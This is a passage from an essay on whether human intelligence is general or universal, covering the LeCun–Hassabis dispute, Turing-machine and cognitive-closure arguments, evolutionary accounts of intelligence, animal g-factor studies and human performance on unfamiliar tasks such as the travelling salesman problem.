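Goldfeder and colleagues go further and use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI whose scope is "literally anything computable", including Legg and Hutter's. This fails against Legg and Hutter's definition, because their measure is an average with unequal weights and doesn't require an agent to be the best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also rephrase the theorem as an argument about energy: an agent that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. But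 that is a separate argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share in advance. A learner can wait to see which tasks it meets, and the energy it uses to learn one may also help with others that have the same structure.

The argument about resources is partly right. Computable problems can be arbitrarily complex, but a brain can store only a limited amount, so some of these problems must be too large for any unaided person. This is true even if a human with unlimited time and paper could carry out every computation. The limit also applies to every physical machine.

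The theorem leaves open whether people would do well on average over computable problems weighted by simplicity. They may well, since they generally prefer simple patterns, but their score is undefined until someone chooses a reference machine. The theorem also leaves open whether people could learn nearly everything that is learnable in our universe. To show that human intelligence is ad hoc in this second sense, Chollet needs problems that people can't learn to solve, even though the problems could arise in our universe and have a pattern that some feasible learner could find.

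## Whether a human could in principle learn anything

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He considers human intelligence highly specialised and says our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

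Hassabis accepted, citing the no free lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that such a system can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and the models behind chatbots as "approximate Turing Machines".

LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people "suck" at it because they don't have enough memory to search the possible moves. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess, along with science and the 747. LeCun treats limited memory as part of what a human mind is, while Hassabis treats it as a practical constraint on a design that could in theory do much more.

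In 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues replied to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had made the same objection. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program. Even if brains are, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The two men are closer on other matters. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that both had separately said that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He adds that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

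### The argument from Turing machines

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape that never runs out, and a fixed table of rules determines what it does next. A task is computable if some Turing machine can do it. Hassabis's post is short, but if paper serves as the extra memory, his argument seems to be this:

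1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. Someone who can carry out any computation can learn anything computable, given enough data.
3. A mind that can learn anything computable is general.
4. So human minds are general.

If everything in the universe is computable, this conclusion comes close to what Chollet meant by "universal", despite the distinction Hassabis draws. Hassabis leans towards the view that everything is computable. In an unofficial transcript, Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, he says nobody has found anything non-computable in the universe so far. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), he treats what a Turing machine can model as an open question.

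A person with paper can carry out any computation. Turing arrived at his machine by analysing what human clerks do when they calculate by fixed rules, and very few rules are needed. In 1962 Marvin Minsky published a universal machine, one that can imitate any other from a description on its tape, with a table of no more than 28 entries, which a patient child could follow. But someone who completed one step a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would get through only about 2.5 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a second or so.

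It is less clear what "enough memory" means for a brain without paper. In a 1988 paper quoted on the blog New Savanna (2022), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn point out that a Turing machine keeps its memory separate from its program, so a longer tape doesn't change the program. In a network of neurons, adding memory means adding cells or connections, which changes how the network computes. A brain with unlimited memory might therefore be a different kind of mind.

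A person with enough paper can carry out any computation, but so can a 1980s home computer or the IBM computer that ran Deep Blue, if someone keeps supplying memory. If this were enough to make a mind general, Deep Blue's hardware would have been as general as Kasparov. So the argument that a human could learn anything depends on whether being able to carry out any computation means being able to learn anything.

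### Following a method and finding one

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Philosophers still argue about whether the man and the book together understand Chinese. But the man hasn't learned the language in any ordinary sense, because he couldn't answer anything without the book.

Chollet similarly distinguishes a solution from the process that found it. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution down as a program, the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to record a proof. The intelligence lies in the process, because the engineer can apply it to a vast range of other problems.

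A good reply for Hassabis would be that learning is also a computation. A person who can carry out any method by hand can carry out a method for finding methods. They could try every possible program, starting with the shortest and giving each more time on every round, until one produced an answer that passed a check. This will eventually work for any problem that some program can solve and whose answers can be checked.

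However, "eventually" could be an impractically long time. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs up to 100 bits long, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says AI researchers have made the mistake of overlooking search time before. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver on the principle that a machine can solve any problem by searching for a solution if it can recognise one. He says they didn't realise that the search usually takes far too long.

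His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a group of cities. There are 181,440 possible trips through 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ through 20. A computer checking a billion trips a second would need about two years for 20 cities and ten million years for 25. Mathematicians have solved cases with tens of thousands of cities by using methods that rule out most trips without checking each one. Very few people could have invented those methods, though anyone with enough paper could follow them.

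Taken literally, the claim that a Turing machine can learn anything computable is also false. Suppose a learner uses a computable method to predict each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. We can construct a sequence by working out the learner's prediction at each step and writing down the other symbol. This sequence is computable because the learner's method is, but the learner gets every symbol wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. So if a brain is a Turing machine, there is something computable that it can't learn.

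This counterexample is contrived. To produce such a sequence for a person, someone would need a perfect simulation of that person's brain, and a different learner might predict the sequence easily. Every machine has the same weakness, so humans aren't special in this respect. But it means Hassabis can claim at most that people could learn nearly everything computable.

The condition "given enough time and memory (and data)" creates a further problem because it makes learning too easy. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with the right responses and, in a new situation, looks up the nearest one it has stored. With enough examples, it could master any video game while barely generalising. A definition of generality that allows unlimited experience therefore leaves out the learning efficiency that he wants to measure.

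The two sides also mean different things by "general". Hassabis told CMSWire that it refers to whether a system can acquire new knowledge "across any domain". But Goldfeder and colleagues also quote him as defining AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, a much smaller set than everything computable. LeCun takes "general" to mean able to solve every problem in the world, a standard nothing could meet. If we treat generality as a matter of degree, as Chollet does, LeCun can be right that human intelligence has limits and Hassabis can be right that it is extremely general. They could still disagree about which problems people can learn to solve with realistic amounts of time and data.

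### Paper, calculators and other people

Chollet gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as an example of a human limitation. Long multiplication requires 100 single-digit products, which must then be lined up and added. Most people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, so doing this mentally is nearly impossible, though a schoolchild can do it on paper. Whether this is a limit of human intelligence therefore depends on whether we count the paper as part of the person.

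Some philosophers think a tool can be part of its user's mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that if someone with a failing memory constantly relies on a notebook, the notebook is part of their mind, just as a biological memory would be. But the same reasoning could extend to machines that do much more than store information. LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. If the gadget is part of its owner's mind, then its owner is very good at chess, and anything a machine can do becomes a human ability.

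A more reasonable rule would include tools that store a person's work and exclude tools that do the work for them. Someone multiplying on paper uses it to store the digits, but still has to know how to multiply. Even this distinction is hard to draw, because people seldom discover methods like long multiplication for themselves. Children learn it from adults, and it uses a system of numerals that took centuries to develop. A person without a culture might never learn to do more than count.

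Chollet says in a footnote that people become more general when they pool their efforts over time or use external resources, but that the increase is incremental and "still fundamentally differs from universality". Elsewhere he observes that science as an institution fits common definitions of intelligence, though people rarely call it intelligent. His claim about incremental gains is a sensible description of what has happened so far, but he gives no argument that such gains must always fall short of universality, and sometimes a small addition removes a limit altogether.

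### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch collects examples of changes that make a limited system universal, which he calls jumps to universality. Roman numerals need new symbols, or very long strings of old ones, as numbers get larger. The ten digits we now use can represent any whole number, because the value of a digit depends on its place. Similarly, a few changes turn a single-purpose calculating machine into a computer that can run any program.

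Deutsch believes that human thought made a jump of this kind, and that people are now universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He rejects the objection that aliens could understand things we can't. If they merely had more speed or memory, he argues, we could make up the difference with computers. Claiming that they had some further quality that no computer could supply would mean claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as a belief in the supernatural.

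That last step seems too quick, because something could have a natural explanation that aliens grasp and people don't. Deutsch could answer that the aliens' thinking is a computation, so a person could reproduce it step by step. But that person, like Searle's man with the rulebook, could write down the aliens' answers without understanding them.

The comparison with numerals and computers also has a gap. Mathematicians can prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number and that a universal machine can imitate every other machine. Nobody has a similar proof about explanations because, as Deutsch acknowledges, nobody knows how people come up with them. He may be right that creativity has no partial form, but the history of numerals can only make this plausible, not prove it.

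Deutsch's claim has an advantage over Hassabis's because it concerns finding explanations, not just carrying out instructions. A universal explainer would guess at an explanation, criticise it and improve it, instead of having to try 10³⁰ programs. His opponents dispute whether this works for every problem or only for problems where human guesses tend to be good.

### Problems that may be closed to human minds

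The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes between problems, which people may be able to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. In his example, a rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not one where it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime number and more training won't give it one. Humans are also animals, Chomsky argues, so there are presumably problems that require concepts we can't acquire.

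Besides the analogy, he argues that children learn language quickly from limited evidence because their minds are built to consider some possibilities and ignore others. A structure that makes some things easy to learn will make others hard or impossible, much as the genes that give an embryo arms prevent it from growing wings. Chollet similarly writes that innate priors determine which categories of problem people can solve and are also the source of people's ability to learn.

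In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. His example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We know about consciousness through introspection and about the brain through our senses, and McGinn argues that neither can reveal the link between the two. He doesn't think the link is supernatural, and he thinks another kind of mind might find it simple.

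Priors alone don't establish closure, however. Suppose a learner initially considers the right hypothesis a billion times less likely than a wrong one, and each new observation is twice as probable under the right hypothesis as under the wrong one. After 30 observations the two are about equally likely, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. But if the learner gives the right hypothesis a probability of zero, or has no way of forming it, no amount of evidence will help. Chomsky and McGinn's arguments depend on human minds having limits of this kind, since a low but nonzero prior would only slow learning.

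Another common reply, made by the philosopher Daniel Dennett among others, is that rats can't even wonder about prime numbers, while people can ask how the brain produces consciousness and so already have some grasp of the problem. This weakens the comparison with rats, but people can often state a question long before they have the concepts to answer it. Someone in ancient Greece could ask why children resemble their parents without having any concept of DNA.

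In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish discovering a correct theory from finding it intuitive. Nobody can picture what an electron does in quantum mechanics, but physicists have equations that predict its behaviour extremely well. People may be able to use mathematics and metaphor to represent things they can't imagine. This is a strong reply to Chollet's question because he defines scope in terms of tasks, and a physicist who makes the right predictions has done the task even if the theory isn't intuitive. McGinn also wants an explanation that would make the link between brain and mind intelligible to us.

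Neither side can point to decisive cases. People may eventually solve a problem that is unsolved today, and the problems they have already solved don't show that they could solve the rest. A machine that reliably solved a kind of problem by methods no human could learn to use would be better evidence that some things are beyond human learning, though it would still be hard to tell whether people couldn't learn the methods or hadn't yet found a good way to teach them.

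### Counting the functions a brain can represent

LeCun has another argument that doesn't require an example of a closed problem. Each human eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Suppose each fibre is either active or inactive, and the brain has to learn to answer yes to some patterns of activity and no to others. Every way of assigning the answers is a different function, and LeCun argues that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

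The number of possible functions grows extremely fast with the number of fibres. Three fibres can form 8 patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, functions that assign yes or no to each pattern. Ten fibres can form 1,024 patterns, which gives about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ functions. In general, *n* fibres give 2^(2ⁿ) functions.

If a complete description of a brain takes 10¹⁶ bits, which allows 100 bits for each of 100 trillion connections, the brain has at most 2^(10¹⁶) possible states and can represent at most that many functions. With n fibres, the functions outnumber the states once 2ⁿ exceeds 10¹⁶, which happens at 54 fibres. With a million fibres, the share of functions that any brain could represent is too small to write out as a decimal.

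This is correct, but it applies to every finite machine. A computer that stored one bit on each of the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe would have too little memory for 266 fibres. The argument shows that brains are finite, which Hassabis never denied. It can't show that they are specialised for human life, because it would apply equally to a machine that could learn everything worth learning.

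Most of these functions, like most possible data, also have no pattern. LeCun tells Manyika much the same thing, that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random. But if nothing could learn these functions from examples, it is odd to count them as human blind spots.

LeCun's reply is that what looks random may depend on the observer. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the detailed motion of its molecules as heat. He suggests that those motions might contain a strong structure that human minds aren't built to notice. That is possible, and it would be a limitation, but counting functions can't establish it. To do that, LeCun would have to identify a pattern that people miss.

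LeCun comes closer to this with a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, but signals from neighbouring points in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons there mostly connect to others nearby.

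A computer could learn the original order of the fibres, unlike a random function. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similarly bright, so their fibres tend to be active together, and a program could use these correlations to work out the order. Storing it would take about 20 million bits, 20 for each fibre. LeCun offers no experimental evidence about the child, and developing brains can reorganise themselves to some extent. But if he is right, this is a learnable task that the human visual system can't learn. An adult with recordings of the signals and a lot of paper could still calculate where each fibre belonged, though that wouldn't enable them to see.

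## How a general ability could have evolved

The child in LeCun's thought experiment would struggle to see because the visual cortex evolved for eyes wired in the usual order. The evolutionary argument for the ad hoc view extends this reasoning to the whole mind. Natural selection preserves inherited changes because they help animals survive and reproduce where they live, not because they would help with problems the animals never meet. So if selection produced the human mind, we should expect it to suit our ancestors' problems and not much else.

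Colour vision fits this expectation well. A banana looks yellow at sunset, even though it then reflects far more red light than yellow, because the visual system corrects for natural changes in daylight. Under the sodium lamps of a car park, the correction fails and red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown. Cosmides and Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, give this example in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), and they think most of the mind works like this.

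### A mind made of specialised programs

Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, the ability to work out solutions to new ones. Animals have a lot of dedicated intelligence. A desert ant that has wandered far in search of food can walk home in a straight line because it has, in effect, added up the distances and directions of its outward journey. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, but mating starts a timer in a male's brain that makes him stop killing pups shortly before his own could be born.

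Cosmides and Tooby think the human mind also contains hundreds or perhaps thousands of specialised programs, which psychologists call modules, for tasks such as learning grammar, choosing food and detecting cheats. They argue that one program could not do all these jobs because success means something different in each. For example, the standards a woman uses to choose food would not help her choose a partner.

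Built-in knowledge helps only where it is true. Babies of two and a half months seem surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another. Assuming that this can't happen helps them learn about the physical world. Assumptions about beliefs and desires help them understand people, but would mislead them about rocks. Cosmides and Tooby cite experiments in which autistic people with normal IQs could say which of four sweets a character was looking at, but not which one he wanted. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, tend to be good at working out what others are thinking but have trouble with simple spatial tasks.

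Cosmides and Tooby conclude that no design is the most intelligent for all purposes, since the best one depends on the goal, the surroundings and the mix of problems. A mind that started as a blank slate, they argue, would have to take seriously the possibility that all objects behave like drops of mercury. That is a good argument against a learner with no assumptions. But a learner could have a general assumption, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, without having many separate modules for things like food, faces or snakes.

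They also accept that people improvise, and call it a profound puzzle how this could have evolved. They tentatively suggest that evolution bundled many modules together and added a "scope syntax", which marks information as true only in certain circumstances. Someone could then consult their knowledge of snakes by imagining a snake, without believing that one was there. They give little detail on how the bundling works. Tooby chuckled and said "To heck if I know!" when somebody at a 2006 conference asked what he made of general intelligence, as Kaufman (2011) recalls in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*

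The missing detail matters because specialised parts can make up a very general whole. A NAND gate is an electronic component that performs only one operation. It outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Yet an engineer with enough NAND gates can build a circuit for any function that turns a fixed number of 0s and 1s into a 0 or a 1. So even if each program in the mind evolved to solve a single ancestral problem, the range of the whole mind would depend on how people can combine those programs.

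### Kanazawa's theory of novelty

Kanazawa (2004), in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, accepts all of Cosmides and Tooby's modules and adds one more, for problems that no other module covers. He describes life on the African savanna as so constant that our ancestors rarely had to think. Occasionally, though, lightning set fire to the bush near a camp, a drought destroyed the usual foods, or a flash flood cut someone off from their band. People who could reason their way out of such emergencies were more likely to survive. Kanazawa says this ability is g, and that it matters so widely today only because nearly everything around us is new.

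The theory predicts that intelligent people are better at solving evolutionarily novel problems but no better at familiar ones. Kanazawa tested this with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that includes a ten-word vocabulary test. The table gives some of his correlations, adjusted for age.

| Outcome | Correlation with vocabulary score |
|---|---|
| Formal schooling | 0.53 |
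| Income | 0.19 |
| Ever married | 0.00 |
| Number of children | −0.12 |
| Lifetime number of sexual partners | 0.03 |
| Frequency of evenings with friends | 0.07 |
| Frequency of evenings with siblings | −0.16 |

Every row has a sample of more than 8,000 people, but the last five rows record what people did, not how well they could do it. Having two children instead of four is not a failure to solve a problem. Kanazawa concedes that very bright people may not want to marry or have children, but his reply that they are still less successful in the Darwinian sense shifts the argument from ability to reproduction.

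His evidence on navigation is better because it involves an actual task. Experimenters led 106 people on a winding walk through a wood, asked them to point towards the start and then had them lead the way back. Their success correlated with their scores on a reasoning test at −0.08, which is effectively zero. He also cites a study of 873 Dutch adults in which emotional intelligence correlated with general intelligence at only 0.08, but that study measured emotional intelligence by asking people about themselves.

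Kanazawa's weakest evidence is a table of average national IQs, with lower figures for sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere. He reasons that people there needed less general intelligence because their surroundings were more familiar to the human brain. Wicherts and colleagues (2010) criticise several such studies, including a later one by Kanazawa, in *Why national IQs do not support evolutionary theories of intelligence*. They object, among other things, that these studies ignore the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores or assume it was the same everywhere. Scores that can rise by several points in a generation are poor evidence of what happened over tens of thousands of years.

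The label "domain-specific" is also misleading, because Kanazawa's domain is whatever our ancestors did not regularly encounter, which includes nearly every possible task. If a module worked throughout that domain, human intelligence would be close to universal. His account of how the module evolved gives no reason to expect such breadth, because fires, droughts and floods are a tiny and fairly similar sample of the things a human might find new.

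### Whether g can be an adaptation, and novelty a problem

Borsboom and Dolan object that Kanazawa's theory isn't about g, even if he is right about a module for new problems. Because g is a dimension on which people differ, they call it a category mistake to say that it exists inside a person, as an adaptation does. A theory of g would have to explain why people differ as they do, which Kanazawa says his theory does not attempt.

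Borsboom and Dolan describe two possible evolutionary explanations for differences in intelligence between people. The differences might be random variation around a common design, as much of the variation in height may be. Or selection might maintain them because they are useful. Among arctic char, for example, some eat plankton and others eat fish, so the same water can feed more of them. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has suggested that intelligence, facial symmetry and strength are correlated because they all reflect general fitness, which makes it easier to choose a good mate. None of these explanations requires a mechanism for solving problems in general, and Borsboom and Dolan don't endorse any of them.

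Kanazawa replied in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research* (2010) that general intelligence may be an adaptation even though people differ in it, just as everyone walks on two legs but some people run faster than others. Penke and colleagues answered in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* (2011) that running speed also depends on the heart and on the motivation to train, so it doesn't measure a single adaptation. Similarly, people seem to reach the same g score by using their brains in different ways. This argument is convincing about g, but people might still have a general mechanism for solving new problems.

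Penke and colleagues also deny that evolutionary novelty is a coherent problem for selection to solve. Selection can shape an adaptation only when many problems share a structure, and they ask what lightning, flash floods, television characters and electric light have in common. They add that reasoning works poorly without the relevant information, which is often missing in a new situation. Evolution may more plausibly have dealt with novelty through simple rules of thumb or learning from other people.

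Cofnas (2016) maintains that the hypothesis can be stated coherently. A class of problems can recur even if no single problem in it does. No two floods are the same, but people cut off by one always need to notice what is around them, imagine what might happen and choose between plans. Selection could favour an ability to do those things. But this version of the hypothesis covers only problems with causes a person can discover and objects a person can manipulate, not all new problems.

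### Testing familiar and unfamiliar rules

The Wason selection task tests Kanazawa's predictions more directly. Participants get a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and four cards, each with information about P on one side and Q on the other. They must turn over only the cards that could show that someone broke the rule. The right choices are the cards that show P and "not Q". Most people do badly when the rule is abstract, but much better when it is about cheating or danger. Cosmides explains this with a module for detecting cheats.

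Kanazawa cites a study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West that partly supports his theory. Students who solved an abstract version of a reasoning problem averaged 1,270 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, compared with 1,187 for those who failed. On two versions about cheating, the gaps were only 36 and 9 points. Other studies contradicted these results, but most of them used very few problems, so they measured each person's ability only roughly.

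*General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011) tested 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge. The students read 14 short scenarios, each with five cards, and had four seconds to make a decision about each card. In one scenario, Joe tells his friends that anyone who orders beer at dinner must buy him a drink at the bar. To catch cheats, he needs to check the friends who ordered beer and the friends who didn't buy him a drink. Other scenarios were about precautions, such as wearing a wetsuit in cold water, or about arbitrary rules, such as keeping diet soda in purple containers.

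The students were quicker and more accurate with rules about exchange and precautions than with arbitrary rules, as believers in modules would expect. But g, estimated from six other measures, correlated with accuracy on all three kinds of rule, at 0.44 for exchange, 0.36 for precautions and 0.25 for arbitrary rules. Kanazawa's theory predicts correlations of about zero for the first two, which were the highest.

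Kaufman and colleagues think the order of the three figures mostly results from measurement error, because scores on the arbitrary rules were the least consistent. The reliabilities, which would be 1 for a perfectly consistent test, were 0.73, 0.67 and 0.48. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the test's reliability gives 0.51, 0.44 and 0.36. So measurement error explains only part of the difference, and the g factor still correlates least with the arbitrary, unfamiliar rules.

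This is good evidence against a g that is used only for novel problems. It is less informative about modules, because the familiar rules involved situations common in the students' own lives as well as in human evolution. Teenagers have years of practice dealing with friends who don't pay their share, but no such experience with purple soda containers. The students were also cleverer than average, and the four-second limit may have changed how they reasoned.

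Kaufman and his colleagues suggest that general intelligence evolved for any situation too complex or unpredictable for a module to handle reliably, whether it was new or not. For example, dealing with other people was very familiar to our ancestors, but life in a growing group with a complicated culture would keep presenting them with situations that no simple rule could cover.

### How breadth could be worth its cost

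Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, make a fuller case for mechanisms that work across many kinds of problem. They argue that our ancestors' environment was far from stable, contrary to what Kanazawa assumed a year later. Ancient pollen shows that Europe repeatedly switched between moist forest and cold, dry steppe during the past million years, sometimes within decades. They also point out that human brain size increased most when the climate varied most. The pollen is indirect evidence, since much of human evolution took place in Africa, but it makes it hard to assume that the environment was constant.

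A general problem-solver could try endless things and has no way of telling which of them matter. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this difficulty the frame problem. Chiappe and MacDonald answer that evolution supplied motives. Hunger gives a child a goal and a signal that the child has reached it, but the child can get food by crying, copying a sibling or making an elaborate plan. Selection can therefore fix what an animal wants and favour any method that gets it, however flexible.

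Chiappe and MacDonald think the most important general mechanism in humans is the control of attention and working memory, much as in process overlap theory. Patients with frontal lobe damage scored 20 to 60 points lower on the Culture Fair test than healthy people with similar knowledge. Chiappe and MacDonald also contrast speech with reading. Children pick up speech without lessons, but reading combines language and vision in a way too recent for humans to have evolved for it. Most children have to work at reading, and their success correlates with IQ at about 0.6 to 0.7.

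A general ability could be worse than a specialized module at every single task and still bring a much larger benefit for the resources it uses, because it helps with many more tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of emergency, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a person during their lifetime. A module that dealt perfectly with one kind would save one life in 10,000, which might not justify the resources needed to grow and run it. A general ability that handled only half the cases of each kind would save about 5 lives in 100.

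Chollet relies on something like this when he says that evolution favoured adaptability, and it explains how selection could produce a broad ability without favouring breadth itself. But only emergencies that actually happened contribute to the total. Selection could not have favoured an ability to solve kinds of problem that no ancestor ever met, because it would not have improved anyone's chances of survival. Nor could selection have removed such an ability for being useless, unless it had drawbacks. If humans can solve problems beyond the range their ancestors met, that ability must be a by-product.

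Evolved abilities can have far-reaching by-products, such as linear algebra, and the evolutionary argument sets no upper limit on them. But it does make universality something of a coincidence. Anyone who believes human intelligence is universal has to explain why a mechanism good enough for floods and family conflicts would also be good enough for everything else. Deutsch's jump to universality is one possible explanation, if it happened.

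### General intelligence in other animals

If flexible problem-solving is useful wherever life is unpredictable, other animals should have some of it too. Ravens can reach meat hanging from a perch on a long string by pulling the string up with the beak, holding the slack with a foot and pulling again. Chiappe and MacDonald cite the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who found that some ravens solved this suddenly rather than by gradual trial and error, and did not pull if a rock was on the string. Crows in the wild have used passing cars to crack palm nuts.

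Such feats show flexibility but not a g factor, because finding one requires testing many animals of the same species on many tasks. In one study of rats, a general factor from five tests accounted for 34 per cent of the variance, which Chiappe and MacDonald call comparable to human results. That comparison makes the rats' general factor look stronger than it is. If the figure is for a first component, the earlier formula gives an average correlation of only about 0.18 between tests, and the first component of five completely unrelated tests would still have accounted for 20 per cent of the variance.

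Studies of monkeys and apes have given mixed results. In 2009, Banerjee and colleagues tested cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on a broad set of tasks. They found a general factor that accounted for a small but significant share of the variance in every task. The lowest plausible values for its correlations with the tasks were just above 0.12, and a correlation that low would account for less than 2 per cent of the variance in a task.

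In 2012 Amici and colleagues reanalysed data on seven primate species, including chimpanzees, gorillas, spider monkeys and macaques. The 17 tasks covered memory, self-control and two kinds of reasoning about objects. The kind of task and the animal's species each accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in performance, while differences between individuals accounted for very little. The researchers concluded that primate minds are at least partly modular.

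Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this literature in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They judged the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, though researchers still had to check that the statistical factor reflected a general ability. They also pointed out that modules can be learned. A practised skill, such as reading for most adults, may be fast, automatic and specialised without having evolved as a separate program. A specialised skill is therefore weaker evidence of an evolved module than Cosmides and Tooby's account suggests.

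In a commentary on the review, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues raised the same objection that Borsboom and Dolan had made to Kanazawa. They argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so it can't show how an animal's cognitive processes work or evolved. The objection is as strong for tamarins as for people, because mutualism or overlapping processes could produce the correlations in either.

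In a 2020 meta-analysis, Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If five tests had that average correlation, their first component would account for about 35 per cent of the variance, almost exactly the figure for the rats. So an animal study can find a factor that looks substantial even when any two tests typically share only about 3 per cent of their variance. The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because it is hard to measure the abilities of a bored or frightened animal, but Poirier and colleagues consider the support for general intelligence in animals relatively weak.

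Some animals also seem clever in one area but not in another. New Caledonian crows make and use tools, but in the experiments reported in *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* (2015), they showed no sign of understanding that a partner could help them as a tool does. Several theories of why some species are intelligent assume that cognitive skills occur together, and *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) questions that assumption.

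If better studies did find a strong g factor in many species, it would show that the positive manifold doesn't depend on language, schools or anything else peculiar to human life. It would not make universality more likely. Chomsky's rat, which can never learn to turn at prime-numbered junctions, might still have a good g score. A shared factor would therefore be an argument against inferring universality from the human one.

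The choice of tests limits the animal evidence as it does the human evidence, perhaps more severely. Experimenters choose tasks that the species can see, reach and handle, usually with food as the reward, and drop tasks that every animal fails. They also tend to choose tasks that people recognise as problems. A test battery for rats contains mazes and hidden food, and no one has included a task because it was equally remote from the lives of rats and humans.

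## How people perform on tasks unlike those of human life

Experimenters can give people much stranger tasks than they can give rats, because people will attempt almost any task once someone explains the rules. A few have asked people to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, navigate four-dimensional mazes, play video games in which nothing looks familiar, or collect rewards in small, randomly generated worlds. These experiments bear more directly on Chollet's question than intelligence tests do.

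Poor results are hard to interpret, however. The task may be beyond human learning, the participants may have needed more practice, or the display may have hidden a pattern they could otherwise have used. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, illustrate the problem of a poor interface with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through facial cues and a speech-generating machine. This would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test, but it was no reason to doubt his intelligence.

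### What people assume from the start

Chollet's list of human priors, which covers objects, agents, number and space, comes from the Core Knowledge theory of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues. According to the theory, people expect objects to affect one another only by touching, and agents to pursue goals efficiently and respond to each other. Their sense of small numbers works for sounds as well as sights, and their sense of space includes whether one thing is inside or outside another.

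Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things, since they tend to look longer at what surprises them. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, raised a screen in front of it and placed a second doll behind the screen while they watched. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Psychologists still argue about which assumptions are innate and which babies learn in their first months, and Chollet treats the list as provisional.

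Other primates appear to share most of these assumptions. Chollet suggests this is because natural selection transfers information into the genes very slowly, so it can record only facts that stay true for a very long time. Such facts can also hold far from human environments; objects are solid on Mars too, for example. A mind that started with only these assumptions would be suited to a world of medium-sized objects, but not to human life in particular.

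People can also get past a false assumption. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space, yet he calculated the planets' orbits from a law that describes such a pull. The list of priors therefore helps to predict where people will learn slowly, but not where they will fail to learn at all.

### Finding the shortest tour

The travelling salesman problem is Chollet's main example of a task that people do well only because it resembles something familiar. He writes that people can find near-shortest tours through a small number of points, in time almost proportional to their number, but do badly at finding the longest tour.

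His source for the first half is MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, who used problems with 10 and 20 points. The evidence about time came later, in 2000, when Graham, Joshi and Pizlo reported that people took a roughly constant time per point. They had tested only six people, including the three researchers themselves, on problems with at most 30 points.

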